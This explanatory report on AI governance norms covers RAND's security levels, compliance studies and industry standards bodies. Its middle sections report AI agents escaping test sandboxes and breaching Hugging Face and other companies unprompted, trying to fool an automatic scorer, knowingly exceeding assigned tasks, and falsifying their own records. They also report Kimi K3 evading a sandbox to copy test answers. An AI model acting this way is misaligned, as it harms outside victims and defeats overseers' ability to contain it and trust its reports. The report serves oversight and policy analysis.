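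The report's funding is harder to assess because RAND attributes it only to "gifts from RAND supporters", without naming them, although its policy is to disclose who pays for its published research. One author, Dan Lahav, came from a security company, Pattern Labs, and is now chief executive of Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A security company can expect more work if AI developers aim for higher security levels. RAND disclosed his affiliation, and someone from another research organisation, the Center for a New American Security, reviewed the report.

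### How far companies have adopted the scale

The idea of tying security to a model's abilities predates the report. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. In such policies, developers promised stronger protection for more dangerous models, and often defined that protection by the attackers it should stop. According to RAND, the policies still lacked concrete plans for security measures. RAND's researchers wanted to supply a rough blueprint and what the report's summary calls a "shared language" for developers and policymakers.

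Google DeepMind took up the scale most directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities. This is second-grade evidence, a norm adopted in writing, and fairly good evidence of influence, because the company used RAND's numbering. But the company was recommending SL4 for some future model, not claiming to have reached it.

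Anthropic's safety levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4. The security measures were meant to stop many of the same attackers as RAND's SL3, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders. RAND considers reducing the risk from insiders a key goal of SL3. Readers who equate the two levels could therefore overestimate the protection Anthropic promised.

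Outsiders have little evidence of which security level a company has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. Her estimate is informed, but she said this was "not publicly stated anywhere", so nobody can check it against published records. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but an outside auditor could inspect them in confidence and publish only the level. RAND's levels don't require such an audit, because the researchers intended them to inform security teams, not to be a standard that companies could pass or fail.

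SL5 remains a research problem. In 2024 RAND called it "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, such as specialised hardware that would let a model answer questions without exposing its weights. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to work out how developers could build a system that meets SL5. The difficulty is partly commercial, because a company that sells access to a model cannot simply lock the weights away. It has to keep using them, usually to serve customers on the internet.

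### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the datasets and models discussed earlier. No human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the involvement of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

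Other developers then disclosed their own failures. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies, because a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Two of the companies learned of the breach only when Anthropic told them, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

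A sandbox built on a research institute's software can still fail to contain a model. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a sandbox based on the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework and copied test answers from GitHub. The fault may lie in how the sandbox was set up rather than in the framework.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine what OpenAI's agents had done. Two METR employees worked with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work.

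The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, because the test's developers hadn't realised that some of the software flaws could not be exploited. Those agents looked for ways to cheat instead.

METR and Redwood also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas The Decoder had described OpenAI's initial disclosure as a case of agents stealing the solutions to a test. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway. Some also falsified parts of their own records, which could mislead a company that relies on them to detect misbehaviour. The investigators found small-scale falsification in about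 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The terms of access probably mattered more. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. The scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes, and the agents' later compromise of its infrastructure. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

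The three researchers had more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI planned for two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when they raised questions and pointed out gaps, for six days in total. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, far too many for three people to read closely, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR's staff also acknowledged knowing that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Social media researchers who need a platform's data face a similar pressure, whereas air accident investigators with legal powers don't depend on an airline's invitation.

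Even so, the investigation is the best evidence in this field that outside researchers can contribute. The researchers used OpenAI's records to correct the public account of the company's failure. They did not assess whether OpenAI has since fixed its test environments.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on containing AI models. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that concern about models escaping during tests had directly prompted the letter, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Reuters, via CNA, reported around 400 signatories, and InfoCom counted 499 six days later. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the two leaders of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme.

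The letter makes three main recommendations, which dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes at length:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should immediately adopt containment that they can be highly confident in. At first they should air-gap these models by default, which means disconnecting them from outside networks.
- Governments and experts should help to set up an international body. It would write standards for methods that allow a model more access to the outside world, and keep a record of containment failures.
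- Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

Reuters also reports that the scientists want independent oversight and consider voluntary commitments by industry insufficient. The companies had recently made such commitments in a White House accord.

Parts of the proposal had already been circulating. Over the summer, METR had asked companies to log incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July to develop ways of measuring AI risks. If governments create an international body, it will be hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

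The quoted recommendation to air-gap models covers deployment as well as testing, although NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes it as a rule for testing. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Read literally, the letter recommends that companies disconnect models like it from the internet by default until containment is good enough to reconnect them. Companies are much more likely to accept this rule for tests than for products, because many customers use these models online.

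### Engineering failure or something more?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. About two weeks earlier, he had told Fortune that the rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In El Destape's fuller account, *Está delirando*, he argues that the agents did what people had designed them to do and that better security could have prevented the incidents. He sees a greater risk in large companies shaping regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

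LeCun and the signatories both treat the breaches as failures of basic security, and the letter's most urgent recommendation is an engineering measure. They disagree about whether the models' behaviour is a separate problem. METR's findings partly support the signatories, because agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds went ahead with it. LeCun could reply that the agents pursued a high score because developers had trained them to, but developers would still have a reason to change the training as well as the sandbox.

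Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act requires makers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it does not create the public international record that the scientists want. It also mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so it applies less clearly to an unreleased model in an American company's test environment.

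Virkkunen's remarks on 9 October and LeCun's interview, which appeared on 1 October, both preceded the letter, although some coverage presented their views as reactions to it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 countries in September. On 11 October, also before the letter, the Trump administration lifted its block on American developers giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to models, which allows more outside testing.

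An earlier appeal shows that a long list of famous signatories may achieve little. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged at the time that the appeal was unlikely to change policy, largely because of American opposition. The October letter gives developers more specific recommendations, so a company could act on the first without waiting for any government. But the US government still opposes binding rules that might slow innovation, and an international body would have limited reach without the US, where most of the companies that disclosed breaches are based.

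In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a letter calling for a global effort to strengthen cyber defences (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). Better defences would help potential victims whatever the source of an attack, but would also shift some of the work of preventing another breach from the developer running the test to everyone else.

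### What outsiders can contribute

RAND and the October signatories dealt with the secrecy of company systems differently. RAND asked insiders and got detailed advice, but had to rely on people with a stake in it. The signatories kept to advice that requires little inside knowledge, such as disconnecting a dangerous test from the internet.

Developers already believed in isolating their tests but failed to do it. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in separate sandboxes, and Anthropic's partner had left its environment online by accident. Repeating the norm will achieve little unless someone checks the sandboxes. The demand for high assurance may be more useful than the rest of the letter's first recommendation. In practice, it means testing the containment before putting a capable model inside it. Academics would need company engineers to help write such tests.

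Progress may be slow even with that help. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that computer security will take years to become strong enough for robust containment, while AI capabilities advance much faster. The centre campaigns on the dangers of AI, but RAND's researchers also thought that parts of the highest level of weight security might take years to build.

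### Security against openness

Strict security makes it harder for other researchers to check a company's work. A scientist who wants to study how a model reaches its answers may need its weights, which RAND's higher security levels would keep from almost everyone. OpenAI allowed METR's investigators to quote no more than thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, in order to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a company has refused access for that reason or for public safety.

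As a partial solution, RAND suggests that a company's own staff use the weights only through software that lets them run approved operations and prevents them from copying the model. The same approach could work for visitors, and it resembles the trusted research environments proposed for dangerous biological data. It would allow more research than a complete ban on access, though the company would still decide who had access and what they could run.

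RAND excludes open-weight models from its security levels because their weights are already public. It says developers should consider, before releasing a model, whether its risks justify restricting it. According to Information Age, Nvidia, Microsoft and 50 other technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in 2026 to promote open-weight models, which Nvidia says give defenders more capable tools and more transparency. Defenders do benefit from a model they can inspect and run on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest because it sells the chips many of them would use.

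Attackers can download the same open-weight models as everyone else, and each user is responsible for containing their own copy. A developer can air-gap a model during its own tests, but after the release anyone with suitable hardware can connect a copy to the internet. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got out of its sandbox to copy test answers.

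## Do companies follow norms that no one can enforce?

OpenAI's sandbox failure became public because the agents broke into another company's systems, but most broken norms have no victim who will notice. If a company promises to document its training data and doesn't, outsiders find out only if they check. Since 2023, several research teams have checked, mostly by reading what companies publish and sometimes by watching what their software does.

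### Most norms have no means of enforcement

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI that organisations had published between 2001 and 2019. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report that about 30% publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

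The 30% is a generous count. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, lists staff training, internal procedures and public commitments as mechanisms, as well as third-party verification. A company that trains employees in its own principles therefore counts as having a mechanism, though outsiders cannot tell whether the training changes anything. Nearly four in five programmes were sets of principles, recommendations or strategies. Only 16 were certification or similar voluntary schemes, and 12 were voluntary moratoria or bans.

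A programme that mentions no enforcement mechanism can still acquire one later, as the Asilomar statement did when the NIH attached it to grants. Insurers could make compliance a condition of cover, according to *Soft law 2.0*. Video game publishers set up their own age ratings to avoid a law. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, which discusses the same survey, lists two things that made soft law more effective, credible indirect enforcement and a perception that the rules were legitimate. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that organisations will certainly abandon a programme if enforcing it is not in their interest.

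### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have used three editions of the same index to test whether companies follow one norm, openness about how they build and sell AI. The index covers developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the team set out both to measure how much information developers shared and to encourage them to share more.

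A company can earn up to 100 points, one for each piece of information it discloses adequately. The points cover what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. For example, a company earns one point for naming its five largest sources of licensed training data. Two researchers independently score each item, and the company can then contest the result.

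| Edition | Developers scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Scores for training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | Data 20%, access to data 20% |
| May 2024 | 14 | The developers | 58 | Data 34%, access to data 7% |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | How companies acquired data 31%, what the data contained 15% |

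The averages are not directly comparable, though they look like a rise followed by a collapse. In 2024 the indicators stayed the same, but the team began asking developers to file their own reports. The new information developers released for these reports added 14.2 points to the average score, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Without it, the average would have been about 44. Some companies will evidently disclose more if researchers ask them to and publish the scores, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone.

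The team then made the test harder. Of the 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 55 were new, 36 came from revising, splitting or merging old ones, and nine stayed the same. A company could therefore have lost points without becoming more secretive. The team also scored some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney.

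Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI said that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power. Neither company gave this information in 2025. Of nine companies that the team scored in both years, seven lost points. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. Fewer developers took part, with 14 of the 19 the team approached doing so in 2024 and seven of 23 in 2025.

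Training data was among the weakest subjects in all three editions. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the five items on what their data contained, such as its size and mix of languages. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points for disclosing how it acquired its data, while IBM earned all 12 and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data.

Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but IBM faces the same copyright law. They suggest that customers partly explain why some companies disclose more than others. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) mainly sell to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. IBM advertises that some rival models were trained on pirated data, so its customers may be rewarding it for openness. IBM may also disclose more because it has less to hide,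 and we can't tell from the index which explanation is right.

The team scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all of them finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, a ranking can raise the worst performers to a mediocre level but do little more.

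The index rewards disclosure, not good conduct, so a company could train on pirated books, say so clearly, and earn the point. The researchers disclose their own ties to AI companies and policy. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped draft the EU Code of Practice. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and took no further part. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which the team didn't score.

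### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on subjects such as outside testing, security and research on risks to society. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew up 30 yes-or-no items based on the commitments' wording. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised.

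The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others.

Companies did much worse on protecting model weights. The commitment covered secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which scores 100% in their table but appears elsewhere in the paper among 11 companies that scored zero. Either way, most of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

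The companies may have protected their weights without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. In the later 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed measures against theft of their weights, partly because some made new disclosures for the index. The two groups of companies are different, but the later figure suggests the earlier one understated what companies were doing.

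Disclosure can also overstate compliance, because a company earned the point for describing a security measure whether or not the measure worked. Some points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum on safety standards just by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The highest score, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images as AI-generated, but half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and earned their points automatically.

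Vague wording made scoring harder. The two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of their judgements. Meta, for example, earned the point for a promise to protect children because it works with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as success, suit the company making them, and include a way for the public to check.

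Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a promise had changed a company's behaviour. For example, all 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but doing so also helps to sell the models. The first seven companies to sign scored higher than the eight that followed (69% compared with 45%), and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

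### Do AI crawlers obey websites?

Crawlers allow a more direct test, because researchers can record what the crawlers do instead of relying on what companies say. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to slow down, avoid certain pages or stay away completely.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how bots responded to progressively stricter instructions. A bot that obeys a complete ban should request only the robots.txt file, so the researchers measured compliance as the share of each bot's page requests that were for that file. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine marketing complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, though individual bots varied a great deal. The AI bots' compliance surprised the researchers, who had read many complaints about such bots.

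A later version of *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes a test in which researchers built two websites, one that banned all crawlers and one that banned AI crawlers by name. They monitored the sites from September 2024 to March 2025 and also prompted AI assistants to visit them, including those built into ChatGPT and Meta's products and 23 made by other developers. Large companies' crawlers mostly obeyed the bans, but most of the assistants made by other developers did not. Large companies have reputations to protect, and their crawlers usually identify themselves, so a website owner can tell whom to blame.

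Some apparent violations may come from crawlers that give a false name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a study that found moderate compliance by AI bots and attributed some of the violations to this practice, known as spoofing. Spoofing could get a company blamed for someone else's crawler, or let it avoid blame for its own. Even when a company's crawler complies, the page can still end up in training data if the company gets a copy from an older collection or another supplier.

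A publisher can use robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but not what they may do with the others. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know the name of every AI crawler and hope that each company uses separate crawlers for search and training. In early 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to fix this. The group is writing a shared vocabulary for stating how others may use a page, and a way to include those preferences in robots.txt files and with the pages a site sends out.

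The group aimed to finish by August 2025, but its documents were still drafts at the end of the year. Participants disagreed about which uses the vocabulary should distinguish. A finished standard would make refusals clearer, so companies could no longer use misunderstanding as an excuse. It would not force anyone to comply, because the group's task excludes technical enforcement.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

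A company that pauses development of its main product could lose its place in the market, which is a greater loss than the data it gives up by obeying a website's restrictions. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. This norm came partly from METR, a research institute then called ARC Evals. Keeping the promise while racing its rivals would have been evidence of the fourth grade, compliance at real cost.

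Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic's main reason for promising less was competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. Its example was the top level of a security scale from RAND, which had meant to encourage stronger security but had judged that level to be out of reach.

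Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that the change was understandable but showed that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without firm thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that triggers an alarm. Another objection is that competition was easy to foresee in 2023. A pledge to pause matters only when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic decided not to be bound by it in that situation.

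Anthropic's argument has some merit. One developer's pause might achieve little if several others have similar models, and changing a policy openly is more honest than leaving a promise in writing and ignoring it. But the argument applies equally to every competing company, so probably no voluntary pledge to pause is reliable unless rivals are bound as well. Anthropic did follow a less demanding part of the same policy in May 2025, when it strengthened protections for Claude Opus 4.

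In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for the whole industry to slow down. He set out three steps, but the company committed to only one of them on its own. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. This promise is valuable, and outsiders will be able to tell whether the evaluators get in, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development would be.

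### Companies and governments write their own norms

Amodei's essay added momentum to plans for common rules, and by late 2026 academics had powerful competitors in setting norms. That June, a US executive order set up a review in which companies can submit unreleased frontier models for federal testing up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. The order rules out compulsory licensing, and the Federation of American Scientists calls it a textbook example of soft law.

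On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight before they decided to go ahead by themselves. They hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

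The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator but stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia criticised new oversight. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made, which Wang and colleagues had found the White House commitments did not do. The planners have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

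The companies' model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. But FINRA gets its power from the law. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and a federal agency supervises it. A developer could presumably leave SAFA, or never join, and still sell its models.

Researchers would probably advise SAFA rather than run it. The candidates for chief executive or chair have mostly worked in government or business. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although the planners had not formally approached everyone on their list. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which ties him to one of the three companies. METR tests the companies' models, so its staff could end up checking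 developers against rules that its founder helped write.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies would set up internal controls, appoint an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Academics have no role in the reported steps unless a company chooses a research group as its auditor.

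The auditor could improve on the 2023 commitments, which included no outside check. Much depends on whether auditors can publish their findings, since a confidential report to the board would leave the public no better informed. Meta may have signed because the accord lets each company use its own controls. Zuckerberg opposes common standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

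Critics suspect that large companies are writing rules for their rivals. 李 reports fears that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models will struggle to take part in writing its standards. An audit that Google can easily afford could delay a small company's release by months. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, which partly addresses this concern. But SAFA itself would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so it could include those developers later.

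The critics also have commercial interests. Meta competes with the three companies, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to train a large model, but their charge could still be right. A standards body would be easier to defend if people with nothing to sell decided which models it covered. Academics are better suited to that than to most of SAFA's work, but the reported plans don't include that role for them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

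### Why companies keep some norms and drop others

The table compares five norms by the features that seem most likely to explain what companies did.

| Norm | Cost to the company | Can outsiders see a breach? | Is there a ready-made tool? | Is there a law behind it? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's capabilities | Low, and it helps sales | Yes | Yes, public benchmarks | Partly | All 16 White House signatories did so |
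| Obey robots.txt | Some lost data | Usually, unless the crawler hides its name | Yes | Partly, in Europe | Large companies' crawlers mostly obeyed |
| Describe training data | Risk of lawsuits, and help to rivals | Yes | Yes, datasheets | Yes, in the EU | Most disclosed little |
| Protect weights from theft | High, and rising with each level | Rarely | Partly, RAND's list of measures | Yes, in the EU for the most advanced models | Some adopted RAND's levels in writing, with little proof of compliance |
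| Pause if safeguards fall short | Potentially enormous | Sometimes | No | No | Anthropic withdrew its promise |

The burden of compliance fits the pattern best. Companies largely kept the two least demanding norms, and Anthropic dropped the most demanding one. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data also places little burden on developers, and several say they do it. A ready-made tool helps mainly by reducing the work, which is probably why automatically generated Croissant files spread more easily than handwritten datasheets.

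Making a breach visible is often not enough to get companies to follow a norm. Anyone can see that a company has not described its training data, but most companies still say little about it, because being sued is worse than a low score on a university's index. Visibility works better when someone who notices a breach can act on it. For example, a business customer can buy from IBM instead, and a website owner can block a crawler that ignores the site's instructions.

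Five norms are too few to separate these causes with confidence, especially since the promises that cost the most to keep also tend to be the hardest for outsiders to check. IBM's perfect score on training data shows that a company can keep an expensive norm if it has its own reasons.

Copyright suits make it risky for companies to describe their training data, but the EU's AI Act also makes it risky to withhold that information. Wan and colleagues didn't think the Act had yet affected how much companies disclosed in 2025, but they noticed that Google had added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, matching a category in the EU Code. This is fairly good evidence that the Code influenced Google, because the category is distinctive. However, Bommasani, one of Wan's coauthors, helped write the Code and may be inclined to see its effects.

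The team expects the Act's compulsory summaries of training data to raise scores in the next edition, and it matched its new indicators to the EU's template to measure the change. If scores for training data do rise after the Act, following three editions of secrecy, the main reason will be the threat of fines.
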